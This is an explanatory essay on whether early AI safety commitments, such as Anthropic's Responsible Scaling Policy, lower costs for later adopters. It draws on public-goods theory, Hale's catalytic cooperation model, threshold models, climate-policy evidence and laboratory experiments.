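# Do early movers make AI safety commitments cheaper for those who follow?

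## Early movers, later adopters and the three kinds of harm

AI safety commitments are undertakings by companies or governments to limit the harm that AI systems cause. They can be public promises, technical standards or laws. An early mover is a company or government that makes such a commitment before most of its peers, and a later adopter is one that makes the same or a similar commitment after others have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, so it matters a good deal whether early movers make commitments cheaper for later adopters.

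In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to capabilities. Once a model could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to meet stricter standards for security and release. If it could not meet them in time, it would have to pause the training of more powerful models. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how a developer will test for and respond to dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models.

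A rival developer deciding whether to write such a policy can build on work Anthropic has already done. Anthropic's text is public, and the company offered it as inspiration to others facing similar decisions. ARC Evals, which has experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, advised Anthropic and could bring what it learned to the next developer. But a good template does little to make a policy cheaper to carry out. Anthropic expected its stricter standards to need "intense research and engineering effort", and a pause would delay a follower's work and reduce its sales however well somebody else had drafted the policy. The rival may also be tempted to write no policy, benefit from whatever safety Anthropic's restraint brings, and keep selling if Anthropic ever stops.

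OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging them. This fits the idea that early action lowers the cost of following but does not establish it, since both companies may have had other reasons to publish. Anthropic put its existing safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost, but it thought that safeguards for much more capable models might prove impossible without collective action. Companies can therefore adopt similar frameworks without adopting the costly measures in them, so the cost of those measures needs watching.

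The rival might benefit from Anthropic's head start through a catalytic effect, in which earlier action by others lowers the cost of acting or raises its benefit. The concept is part of "catalytic cooperation", a model Thomas Hale developed for climate policy, in which early action changes the costs and preferences of others so that participation grows over time.

### Who can take part, and in what

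Developers matter most because they hold the technology. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022, according to Just Security's essay *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. Developers can make voluntary commitments, which no law compels them to keep, and follow technical standards, which are agreed specifications for testing, documenting or securing a system. National governments and state governments such as California's can pass laws and punish those who break them. International bodies can issue recommendations and convene their members, but they can rarely compel anyone, and the essay criticizes their structures for leaving little room for companies to take part directly.

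Legislatures may also adopt measures that companies introduced first. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Each of these actors has reasons to hold back. Companies profit from releasing more powerful models quickly. Most states, according to Just Security, worry more about regulating too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. Chatham House (2026) adds that countries chasing growth will not accept regulatory friction and that geopolitical rivals cannot trust each other to limit military uses. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that governance below the national level fails once the reward for a risky act outweighs the disapproval it attracts. National standards,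 they argue, are better at controlling how people use AI systems but hold up less well when countries race to develop them. These accounts repeatedly point to a penalty for acting alone, and a catalytic effect would matter because it would reduce that penalty for whoever comes next.

### Public goods and free-riding

Economists usually explain the rival developer's temptation with the concept of a public good, which is non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can shut others out of the benefit). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as global examples. Ocean fish stocks don't qualify because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest, and satellite networks don't because the operator can refuse access.

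Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others paid for without contributing to it. Suppose ten developers are each considering a safety measure that costs $4 million. Each adoption makes a shared disaster less likely, which saves every developer, including the adopter, $1 million in expected losses. If all ten adopt, each receives $10 million in benefits for its $4 million, a net gain of $6 million. A developer that stays out while the other nine adopt receives $9 million and pays nothing. Staying out is also better if nobody else adopts, since a lone adopter would pay $4 million to save itself $1 million. If *c* is the cost of the measure, *b* is the benefit that one adoption brings to each developer, and *n* is the number of developers, this problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, because each adoption then saves the group more than it costs but saves the adopter less.

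A private benefit can spring the trap. This is whatever an actor gains from its own safety measure regardless of what others do, such as fewer lawsuits or more trusting customers. If the measure brought its owner $3.5 million in this way, adopting it alone would pay. So would a large enough fall in cost. If the tests and tools of earlier adopters cut the price from $4 million to $800,000, even a purely selfish latecomer would join. (The example leaves out the sales that a developer might win while its rivals hold back, which would pull the other way.)

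A lower risk of catastrophe closely fits the definition of a public good, since it reaches everyone whether or not they contributed. Published safety research fits fairly well too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes such research as having large upfront costs and large spillovers to others, so that a joint research programme would supply something close to a public good. The inputs fit less well because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, one organisation can use up computing power, funding and specialist staff or keep them from another.

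Many writers therefore expect too little investment in safety. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies bear the costs of safety measures themselves but cannot capture all the benefits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same reasoning to countries, which gain when others restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own advantage. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, blamed "privatized profits but socialized harms". But these are all statements of the same theory, so their number adds little to the evidence for it.

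*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that ordinary markets reward safety when customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and when accidents lead to lost sales, lawsuits or regulation. With AI, customers can seldom judge the risk, and some of the victims are not customers. A car with faulty brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. The problem of harm to people who aren't customers would remain even if all ten developers in the example cooperated perfectly, because they would still count only their own losses.

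The gap between what safety is worth to society and what a company can gain from it could be large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value people place on their own survival and infers that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even with no weight on future generations. The benefit falls on whole populations, and no single company could collect it.

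Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a provider whose language model serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers. The provider and the agencies can all pay for extra safety training, but the provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only itself. Competing agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, presumably because an agency with lower costs takes business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little in the training that benefits all agencies, because its fees do not capture all the value that this training creates. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

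*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models catastrophic harm as a possible disaster that would permanently end the profits of two profit-maximising firms. If the danger is low enough, the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps two evenly matched firms pausing together. In other cases, evenly matched firms can both choose to pause without a government requiring it, provided their systems have not gone too far past the safe level. Free-riding is therefore a strong tendency but not inevitable, and much depends on how much of the disaster's harm the firm itself would bear.

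How much early movers help their followers also depends on how many actors have to contribute, a distinction that *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) draws from the wider literature on collective action. One laboratory can invent a better test for dangerous capabilities and everybody can use it, but holding back a dangerous system achieves little if another developer releases an equivalent one the next month. Early movers can plausibly do a lot for their followers when one contribution is enough, but may fall behind when others must also contribute.

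Blomquist and colleagues raise further difficulties with calling AI safety a global public good. A powerful state may gain enough from safety to provide it alone (its own *b* exceeds *c*) and so need no persuading, though uncoordinated moves by great powers could still intensify a race. Talk of a shared global responsibility can lead people to hold the leading developers less responsible than they should. Safety work also often overlaps with work that makes systems more capable, which gives an early mover a reason to keep its methods secret. Later adopters save nothing from those methods if they can't see them.

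### Individual, collective and distributional harm

The ten developers faced a disaster that would hit all of them. Many of the harms that AI safety measures address would not hit every developer, and developers' incentives depend on the kind of harm.

Individual harm is harm to identifiable people. If someone uses an AI tool to fake a sexual image of a classmate, the classmate can complain and perhaps sue. Bengio and colleagues consider such abuse well documented, although systematic data on how common it is are limited.

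Collective harm is harm to people at large, wherever the system that causes it was built. An epidemic that terrorists start with an AI system's help would be one example. For a sense of scale, Anthropic (2023) defined the catastrophic risks in its first policy as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although an epidemic kills individuals, the harm is collective because nobody can say beforehand who the victims will be, and because a country cannot protect its people by regulating only its own developers.

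Distributional harm is a shift of income, power or access from some groups, companies or countries to others. When a firm replaces its call-centre staff with an AI system, income may move from the staff to the firm's owners and to the system's developer, possibly in another country. The staff would then be worse off even if total income rose.

A biased hiring system can cause both individual and distributional harm. If it scores qualified older applicants too low, each person it wrongly rejects suffers an individual harm, and over thousands of decisions jobs also move from older workers to younger ones, which is a distributional harm. If the system made the same number of unfair rejections at random, it would wrong just as many applicants without moving jobs between age groups. An employer that paid compensation to every wronged applicant would still leave the shift in jobs in place. It is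 therefore better to classify effects than systems, and to ask which effect a safety measure reduces.

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, divides harms differently, into individual harm, collective harm (the sum of the harms to a group's members) and societal harm (harm to an interest all of society shares, such as equality, democracy or the rule of law). Smuha's "collective harm" is much narrower than harm to people at large. Tan (2023) finds the boundary between collective and societal harm unclear.

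Individual, collective and distributional harms each give a would-be adopter a different reason to act or to wait. A country that outlaws faked sexual images protects its own residents even if no other country follows. The free-riding problem applies almost fully to collective harms such as an epidemic. With distributional harm, the main obstacle may be that those who gain from the shift do not want to stop it, rather than free-riding, and making a remedy easier to adopt does not change that. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that EU rules for AI concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful systems on society.

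Three questions remain. Does action by early movers reduce the burden on later adopters or increase their benefits? Does the answer differ between individual, collective and distributional harms? Which institutional designs would help participation spread where it does not spread by itself?

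## The model in which early action makes later action cheaper

Over two decades, a number of countries, cities and businesses took costly action on climate change without a credible promise that others would do the same. The theory of free-riding predicts that hardly anyone would cut emissions without such a promise. Thomas Hale, who studies public policy at Oxford, developed the idea of catalytic cooperation in response to this mismatch. Hale (2018) argues in *Catalytic cooperation* that where some actors gain by moving first, and their moves make acting more attractive to others, the shortage of actors with a reason to begin is a bigger obstacle than free-riding.

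### What an actor gains by acting

The model starts from a standard formula for collective action:

*g* = *v*[*P*(*A*)] − *c*(*a*)

An actor contributes *a*, at a cost of *c*(*a*). *A* is the sum of everybody's contributions, and *P* converts that sum into an amount of the public good, such as a cooler climate or a lower risk of disaster. The actor values this amount at *v*[*P*(*A*)], and *g* is that value minus the actor's cost. In the earlier example of the ten developers, adoption cost each developer $4 million, and *v*[*P*(*A*)] was $1 million times the number of adopters.

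Hale adds a term for the private benefit, which the contributor keeps for itself:

*g* = *v*[*P*(*A*)] − *c*(*a*) + *b*(*a*)

(The earlier example used the letter *b* for what one adoption brings to every developer. In Hale's notation that belongs to *v*[*P*(*A*)].)

The formula describes catalytic cooperation only under three conditions. One is that private benefits exceed costs for at least some actors. A city that reduces traffic gets cleaner air whatever other cities do, and a country that builds wind farms may worry less about its fuel supply. Hale also counts political and commercial rewards. The mayor of a progressive city may win votes by cutting emissions, and a company with a green brand may win customers.

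Actors must also differ in what they value and what they pay. Rising seas threaten the existence of small island states, while some temperate countries may even benefit from a little warming. Sweden and Costa Rica have rivers that make clean electricity cheap. A large city usually has no oil industry to oppose its climate policy, whereas a national government often does. With enough variation, somebody will move even if the average actor would lose by acting.

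The remaining condition is what Hale calls increasing returns, meaning that *c* falls and *b* and *v* rise as *A* grows. Costs can fall because producers learn and build at larger scale, as happened with wind and solar power, or because later adopters copy policies that others have tried. China, for example, drew on foreign expertise when it designed its emissions trading system, a type of policy that even the European Commission had struggled with. Private benefits rise when a product becomes more useful as more people own it. Drivers of electric cars, for example, can now find many more charging stations than the first drivers could. Hale expects *v* to rise because actors care more about a goal as working towards it becomes normal. Early action also creates companies and customers with an interest in further action, who may eventually be able to outvote or outspend the industries that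 resist it.

### When an actor moves, and what it would take to move it

An actor decides by comparing two payoffs. Let *A* now stand for what others have already contributed. If the actor stays out, it receives *v*[*P*(*A*)]. If it joins, it receives *v*[*P*(*A* + *a*)] − *c* + *b*. It therefore joins when

*b* + Δ > *c*, where Δ = *v*[*P*(*A* + *a*)] − *v*[*P*(*A*)]

Δ is how much the actor values the additional public good that its own contribution provides. Hale states the condition more loosely, expecting action whenever *v*[*P*(*A*)] + *b* exceeds *c*. This is correct for an actor who moves alone, because *A* is then just its own contribution. Once others have contributed, it overstates the actor's gain from joining, because the actor benefits from their contributions either way.

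An actor will thus move alone if it values the public good so highly that even its own small contribution is worth the price, or if its private benefit covers the cost. Otherwise somebody has to make up the difference. The inducement cost, *I*, is the smallest payment or penalty that would make a reluctant actor join:

*I* = *c* − *b* − Δ

For each of the ten developers, *I* was $4 million minus $1 million, or $3 million, regardless of how many others had adopted. In the earlier variation, the private benefit of $3.5 million reduced *I* from $3 million to minus $0.5 million, so a developer would adopt even if no others did.

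Hale also allows for a group whose members gain enough from acting together to tolerate free-riders. If five of the ten developers adopted together, each would receive $5 million in benefits at a cost of $4 million, even if the other five did nothing. In the model, *k* is the contribution at which such a group breaks even, and it shrinks as costs fall or as members value the good more. The group could still break up, because each member would gain a net $3 million by leaving.

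A rise in *v* has a limited effect on free-riding. In Hale's diagram, which plots the payoffs from joining and from staying out against what others contribute, a higher *v* steepens both lines, because an actor that cares more about the climate values everyone's emission cuts more, including those it would benefit from without joining. A higher *v* favours joining only through Δ, which is tiny for a small actor. New norms probably do more to encourage joining through *b*, when voters, customers or staff reward an actor for taking part.

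### Thresholds

An actor that refuses today may join later, because *c*, *b* and *v* depend on what others have done. On Hale's diagram, increasing returns bend the line for joining upwards. If the returns are strong enough, that line crosses the line for staying out, at a level of participation that Hale calls the tipping point, *T*. The diagram describes one actor, so *T* is that actor's threshold, the amount of earlier participation at which it finds joining worthwhile. A whole group joins only if its members' thresholds are close enough together for each actor that joins to bring in the next.

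*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows how much depends on this spacing. In its example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Joining is safer in a larger riot, since the police can arrest only so many people, but individuals differ in how much safety they require. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they will join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the window would still be broken, but nobody else would riot. The two crowds are almost identical, although a newspaper would probably describe the first as radical and the second as law-abiding.

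Granovetter expressed the process as an equation. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share taking part at time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

If 60% are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will riot in the next period. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone with a threshold of *r* or less is already rioting.

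Small differences can have large effects even in less contrived crowds. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just past that point, the number jumped to nearly 100. Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, about half produce one rioter or none, because they happen to lack somebody with a very low threshold.

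The number of adopters is therefore a poor guide to how willing the others are to adopt. If nine of ten developers have not adopted a safety measure, all nine may be firmly opposed, or each may be ready to adopt it once one more developer does.

Hale distinguishes the catalytic model, in which preferences change, from threshold models of this kind, in which preferences stay the same and people respond to what others are doing. The distinction hardly matters for counting who joins, since in both models an actor's decision depends on how many have already acted. It matters more when early movers give up. A rioter loses the safety of numbers when the crowd thins, but solar panels stay cheap after the country that first subsidised them stops doing so. A safety test that a developer has published also stays public if the developer later abandons its policy.

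### Ten developers, one at a time

Suppose again that ten developers are considering a safety measure, but now with different costs. Each developer's net cost, in millions of dollars, is its cost minus its private benefit and minus Δ. One developer has a net cost of −1, so it gains by adopting alone. The others have net costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Each adoption lowers every other developer's net cost by 1.1, perhaps because adopters share their tools.

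The developer with a net cost of −1 adopts first. That lowers the next developer's net cost from 1 to −0.1, so it adopts too. Together they lower every other developer's net cost by 2.2, which is enough for the developer at 2 to adopt. The rest follow in turn, until nine adopters have lowered the last developer's net cost by 9.9 from its original 9. All ten adopt without being paid or threatened, although nine would have refused at the start.

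If each adoption saves the others 0.9 instead of 1.1, only the first developer adopts. The second still faces a net cost of 0.1, so it waits, as do all the later ones. A payment of 0.1 would bring in the second developer, but the third would then need 0.2, the fourth 0.3, and so on. Bringing in all nine remaining developers this way would cost 4.5, compared with 45 if there were no savings. Early action still makes later adoption much cheaper, but each later developer now has to be paid to adopt.

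A group can also stall when the saving is large. Suppose four developers have net costs of −1, 1, 2 and 3, six more have a net cost of 6 each, and the saving is again 1.1.

| Adopters so far | Next developer's original net cost | Saving from earlier adopters | Net cost now | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Joins |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | Joins |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | Joins |
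| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | −0.3 | Joins |
| 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 1.6 | Joins only for a payment of 1.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Joins only for a payment of 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.6 | −0.6 | Joins, and the last three follow |

The chain stops at four because of the gap between 3 and 6. The average net cost in this group is 4.1, lower than the 4.4 in the group where everyone joined, so the developers are, if anything, more willing on average. Two payments, 1.6 to one developer and 0.5 to another, bring in all six for a total of 2.1. Paying each of the six 1.6 at the outset would cost 9.6.

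The payments can also stop once all ten have adopted. Even if the measure costs money every year, each of the six then has a net cost of −3.9, so none wants to leave. Adoption can therefore settle at four, where nobody else wants to join, or at ten, where nobody wants to quit. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding about such models was that a group can have several stable points like these.

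The arithmetic assumes that developers join as soon as they would gain from it. But a developer that expects the cost to fall further may prefer to wait. Each of the six developers at 6 would rather let others go first, or hold out for the larger payment.

### Why more actors can help

In the standard theory, larger groups find it harder to cooperate because each member's contribution is a smaller part of the whole and an agreement among more parties takes longer to negotiate. Hale argues that the catalytic model can reverse this. A larger group is more likely to include a few actors who care enough, or have little enough to lose, to move alone. Those few can start a chain of action even if the group also includes equally extreme opponents, who would offset them in a negotiation but can come last in a chain. A larger group is also less likely to have a wide gap between one actor's threshold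 and the next. Hale therefore sees an advantage in opening climate agreements to cities, states and companies.

Suppose the stalled group with a saving of 0.9 gains ten developers whose net costs fall between those of the existing ones: −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 8.5. Two developers now adopt alone and together save the others 1.8, which brings in the developers at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. All twenty eventually adopt. The newcomers help less if having more developers means that each is smaller. If each adoption saves the others only 0.45, the chain stops at ten of the twenty, with the eleventh just breaking even, though this is still a larger share than the one in ten who adopted before.

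### How contributions add up

The function *P* turns contributions into the public good. Depending on its form, four adopters out of ten may achieve two-fifths of what all ten would, or nothing at all. Hale calls the way *P* combines contributions the "aggregation technology", a term from the economist Todd Sandler.

With emissions cuts, *P* is the sum of all actors' cuts. Every tonne helps, so even a small actor that moves alone gets a little public benefit for its money.

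Other goods require a minimum total. A dam that reaches halfway across a river holds back no water. Writers often call this minimum a threshold too, but it is a property of the good, whereas an actor's threshold describes that actor's willingness to join. Below the minimum, an early mover's Δ is zero, so the early mover needs a private benefit to act at all. The actor whose contribution completes the total gets the full value of the good in return, so free-riding is least tempting just before the minimum is reached.

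For a weakest-link good, *P* is the smallest contribution that anyone makes. Hijackers can choose the airport with the poorest security, so strict checks elsewhere do not stop them. Carlsson, Ek and Lange stress in *All It Takes Is One* that other group members cannot compensate for a low contributor to such a good. Extra effort by one actor adds nothing unless everyone else has already made the same effort. The last holdout has the most reason to join, because its contribution raises the whole group to the higher level, but somebody has to persuade all the others to go first.

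The stalled group of four would supply 40% of a good whose total is the sum of all contributions, if those contributions are equal, but none of a weakest-link good or a good that needs five contributors. Of de Neufville's two cases, a shared safety test is at the opposite extreme from a weakest-link good, because *P* is the largest contribution. The other case, holding back a dangerous kind of AI system, resembles a weakest-link good, so the number of companies with safety policies could rise for years while the risk of catastrophe barely changed.

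### Four premises

The case for expecting early safety commitments to spread by themselves rests on four premises:

1. Some actors adopt for reasons of their own.
2. Their adoption lowers the cost of adopting, or raises its benefit, for the rest.
3. For those still deciding, this saving exceeds the gain from staying out.
4. No gap between thresholds stops the chain before it reaches the actors who matter.

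Hale's formula has no separate term for the competitive advantage an actor gains by staying out while its rivals restrain themselves. This advantage goes beyond ordinary free-riding because a developer may also take customers from rivals that delay their products, and it can take more customers as more rivals hold back. Counting the lost advantage as part of the cost of joining, *c*, might make *c* rise with participation, but the model requires it to fall.

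A small gain of this sort is enough to stop the chain. In the example of ten developers with net costs of −1 and 1 to 9, a saving of 1.1 per adoption brought everyone in. If each adoption also makes staying out more profitable by 0.3 for every developer that has not adopted, it makes joining more attractive by only 0.8. The second developer needs 1, so it does not follow. Any gain above 0.1 per adoption has the same effect in this example. If the gain exceeds the saving, each adoption makes the next one less likely.

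As for the fourth premise, whether a gap matters depends on which developers are beyond it. If the six developers at 6 are small firms with weak models, a chain that stops at four may have achieved most of the safety benefit. If they are building the most capable systems, it has achieved very little. For a weakest-link good, the chain has to reach everyone capable of causing the harm.

### Where Hale expects the model to fail

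Hale names several problems that the model does not fit. With nuclear proliferation, the stakes of free-riding are too high. With refugees, the second premise fails, because one country admitting people does not make it easier for the next to do so. Trade policy affects many actors, but only sovereign states can raise or lower tariffs, which limits the pool of possible early movers. Health, sanitation and gender equality look more promising to Hale, because countries gain from their own progress and many kinds of actors can contribute.

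The claim about climate change also became narrower. The 2018 abstract attributes the three conditions to the problem of cutting emissions as a whole, while the published article, *Catalytic Cooperation* (Hale 2020), attributes them only to "important elements" of it. The theory does not predict how far participation will spread. The working paper leaves open whether increasing returns are strong enough, and actors' thresholds close enough, for a group to tip.

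An agreement may not be able to offer or threaten enough to move some actors, because they place little value on a stable climate and protecting it would cost them a lot. Hale's examples are corrupt regimes with large oil reserves and fossil-fuel companies that look no further than the next quarterly report. In *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration. What happens now?*, Hale (2020) expects industries and countries that depend on fossil fuels to fight harder as others give up those fuels, and notes that the Paris Agreement has no coercive tools for dealing with laggards.

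Hale argues in the 2018 paper that catalytic cooperation may eventually make it possible to coerce holdouts. Once most countries have cut their emissions, they have a reason to form a club and penalise those that have not, for example with carbon tariffs. The penalty would work only if it were at least as large as the holdout's inducement cost.

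## Evidence from climate policy and laboratory experiments

Hale's main example of increasing returns is wind power. In the 1980s California installed more wind power than anywhere else, and Danish firms supplied the turbines. Those firms began to interest the Danish government in turbines, especially after the oil crisis, and it introduced generous incentives. Germany followed in the 1990s with a guaranteed price for wind electricity and overtook California in 1996. The German market cut costs further and attracted Chinese manufacturers, who came to dominate production. China and Texas were soon installing more wind power than Europe or California.

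Between 1970 and 2000 California spent $986 million on research and subsidies for wind power, Denmark $709 million and Germany $1.9 billion. The cost of wind power fell by 85% over the same period. Hale thinks the later boom in China and Texas would have been unthinkable without this spending. The timing is consistent with Hale's view, but we can't tell from it how much of the fall these governments caused, since turbines might have become somewhat cheaper anyway. The model's first premise requires early movers to have their own reasons to act, and Denmark did, including an industry with turbines to sell.

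Costs have since fallen much further. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) put the average cost of electricity from new projects at $33 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind, $44 for solar and $78 for offshore wind. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produce electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would. China, a late adopter, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity that year and three-quarters of the new wind capacity, according to IRENA.

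The steepest cost declines may be over for solar and onshore wind. Solar power cost the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the agency expects slower declines up to 2035. In many markets the main obstacle is now the cost of borrowing, which cheaper panels do little to reduce.

### Do countries follow one another?

*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick 2025) finds that countries are more likely to pass climate laws after others have passed more of them. If free-riding dominated climate policy, countries would do less when others did more. The study counts the climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union passed each year from 1990 to 2024, and compares each country's count with the total for all the others the year before. It adjusts for lasting differences between countries and for each country's steady trend. When the number of laws passed elsewhere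 doubles, a country's chance of passing at least one law the next year is about 19 percentage points higher. That chance averages about one in three.

Two indices measure how strict countries' policies are, one covering 40 countries and the other 49 plus the European Union. On both, when the average score for other countries rises by one point, a country's own score rises by more than 0.8 points the following year.

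These correlations are weak evidence that countries influence each other. In any year, "all the others" is nearly the same group for every country. If cheaper solar panels or a round of climate talks led many governments to legislate over several years, the correlation would appear even if no government paid attention to any other. Melnick presents the results as correlations, not causal effects. The count also includes laws on adaptation and climate research, which do not necessarily restrict anyone.

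Melnick's other test uses American elections. If countries free-ride, others should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump won in 2016, to make up for American inaction, and fewer after Joe Biden won in 2020. Trump's victory made no detectable difference. After Biden's, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%, which is harder to reconcile with free-riding. However, the comparison covers about four years on either side of the 2020 election, so it includes the pandemic and its aftermath. Melnick reports that the result holds after adjusting for calendar month and each country's trend.

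Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. In the study's formal model, a leader and a follower are both unsure whether green investment will pay off. When the leader makes a large effort, the follower has less reason to act, because each further cut in emissions adds less once others have cut a lot. But the follower also infers that the leader expects good returns, and so becomes more optimistic. Learning outweighs free-riding when this added optimism is large compared with the follower's aversion to a risky investment.

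In the model, the follower learns from the leader's actions, before anyone knows the results. A leader that is too optimistic could therefore mislead followers, and a half-hearted one could discourage them. In practice, governments also study each other's policies in detail. South Korea's governing party campaigned in 2020 on a Green Deal modelled on the European Union's plan, and Korean and European officials compared proposals in a working group.

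There is little direct evidence for learning. Melnick uses a survey of about 900 climate negotiators and scientists, who rated the ambition of countries' pledges on a five-point scale. A rating one point higher was associated with policies that were later about 0.02 points stricter on a ten-point scale. Even this small difference might only mean that experts can tell which governments are serious.

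### Pledges and grades

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in the real world, although the participants are usually students playing for small sums. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) imitated the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which each country sets its own climate pledge and others review its progress.

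The 195 students played in groups of five. Each had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 and 15 expensive ones worth €1. Each player received €0.05 for every chip anyone contributed, so an expensive chip returned only €0.25 to the whole group. The better reason to contribute was to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each player €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, and above that the risk fell steadily to zero at 100.

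Each group chose a target, its members announced pledges, and they then contributed in two rounds. In some groups, the players also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end.

Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. It worked best when it came at the end, when nobody could respond to a bad grade, so the prospect of being judged presumably mattered. Groups graded at the end contributed about 69 chips, 19% more than the 58 contributed without grading, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A computer drew the threshold for avoiding catastrophe at random between 50 and 100 chips, so a group could be sure of safety only by contributing all 100. The risk of catastrophe was still 62% with grading at the end, down from 84% without grading.

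Groups that contributed more at the start tended to do better later. In the 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips, players contributed an average of 12.6 chips each in the first round, compared with 5.8 in the 6 groups that gave 50 or fewer. One or two players who gave almost nothing at the start could undermine a group's efforts, partly because others then cut their own contributions. But an expensive chip cost €1 no matter how many chips others had given. The experiment therefore shows what pledges and peer pressure can do without the increasing returns that are central to Hale's model.

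### Choosing a game that can tip

In an earlier experiment, *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) asked groups of five students to vote on which of two games to play. In the ordinary cooperation game, contributing always cost a player more than it returned to that player. Each player earned 10 tokens a round if everyone contributed and 5 if nobody did. In the tipping game, a player earned more by contributing than by not contributing once enough other players contributed. In some groups the threshold was two other players, and full participation earned each player 10 tokens. In the remaining groups it was three, and full participation could earn each player at most 8.

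All 20 groups that were offered the 10-token version of the tipping game adopted it by the second vote. All 20 groups that were offered the 8-token version started with the cooperation game instead, and ten of them never switched, holding out for a possible 10 tokens even as cooperation declined. Across the groups playing the cooperation game, the share of players contributing fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the twentieth. Every group that voted for the tipping game achieved full participation.

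Tipping was less reliable when players could not signal their intentions by voting. Another 20 groups had to play both games before their first vote. Five of them failed to reach full participation in the tipping game, and none of the five chose it afterwards.

The tipping game also did not model a true public good. Players who did not contribute got nothing from the contributions of others, so they could not free-ride. The game resembles a technical standard that is useful only to those who adopt it. The experiment does not show that participation would tip for a public good such as a lower risk of catastrophe.

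### Leaders who commit first

*Luring others into climate action* (Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni, 2015) tested whether a few players could draw in the rest. The 434 participants played in groups of seven. Each player divided 50 units of money between a clean project and a dirty one, which paid more but cost every member of the group a little. If the group put more than 105 of its 350 units into the dirty project, everyone had a 50% chance of losing all their earnings.

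In most versions, players could commit first to a low level of dirty investment. The other players saw how many of these leaders there were before making their own decisions. In some versions, each additional leader also raised the return on the clean project by 2% or 7%. The higher return went either to the leaders alone or to the whole group.

| Rules of the game | Average number of leaders | Average dirty investment by each non-leader | Groups that crossed the threshold |
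|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can lead | – | 27.3 | 89% |
| Leaders, but no gain | 1.7 | 28.8 | 83% |
| Small gain, for leaders only | 2.5 | 29.4 | 81% |
| Small gain, for everyone | 1.8 | 23.6 | 68% |
| Large gain, for leaders only | 4.3 | 27.1 | 56% |
| Large gain, for everyone | 2.5 | 25.6 | 59% |

Leading by example achieved little by itself. The fall from 89% to 83% was not statistically significant, and non-leaders did not follow the leaders' restraint. Leadership helped when it also made clean investment more profitable, which is the core of Hale's argument, but even in the best version more than half the groups crossed the threshold. The experimenters built the higher profits into the game, so the results show how people respond to a catalytic effect, not how often one occurs.

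Sharing the gain also left groups with fewer leaders. When the gain was small, sharing it still led the others to invest more cleanly, and fewer groups crossed the threshold. When the gain was large, sharing it reduced the number of leaders from 4.3 to 2.5, which cancelled out the followers' better behaviour. An early mover that shares what it has learned may therefore help later adopters but weaken the incentive to move early.

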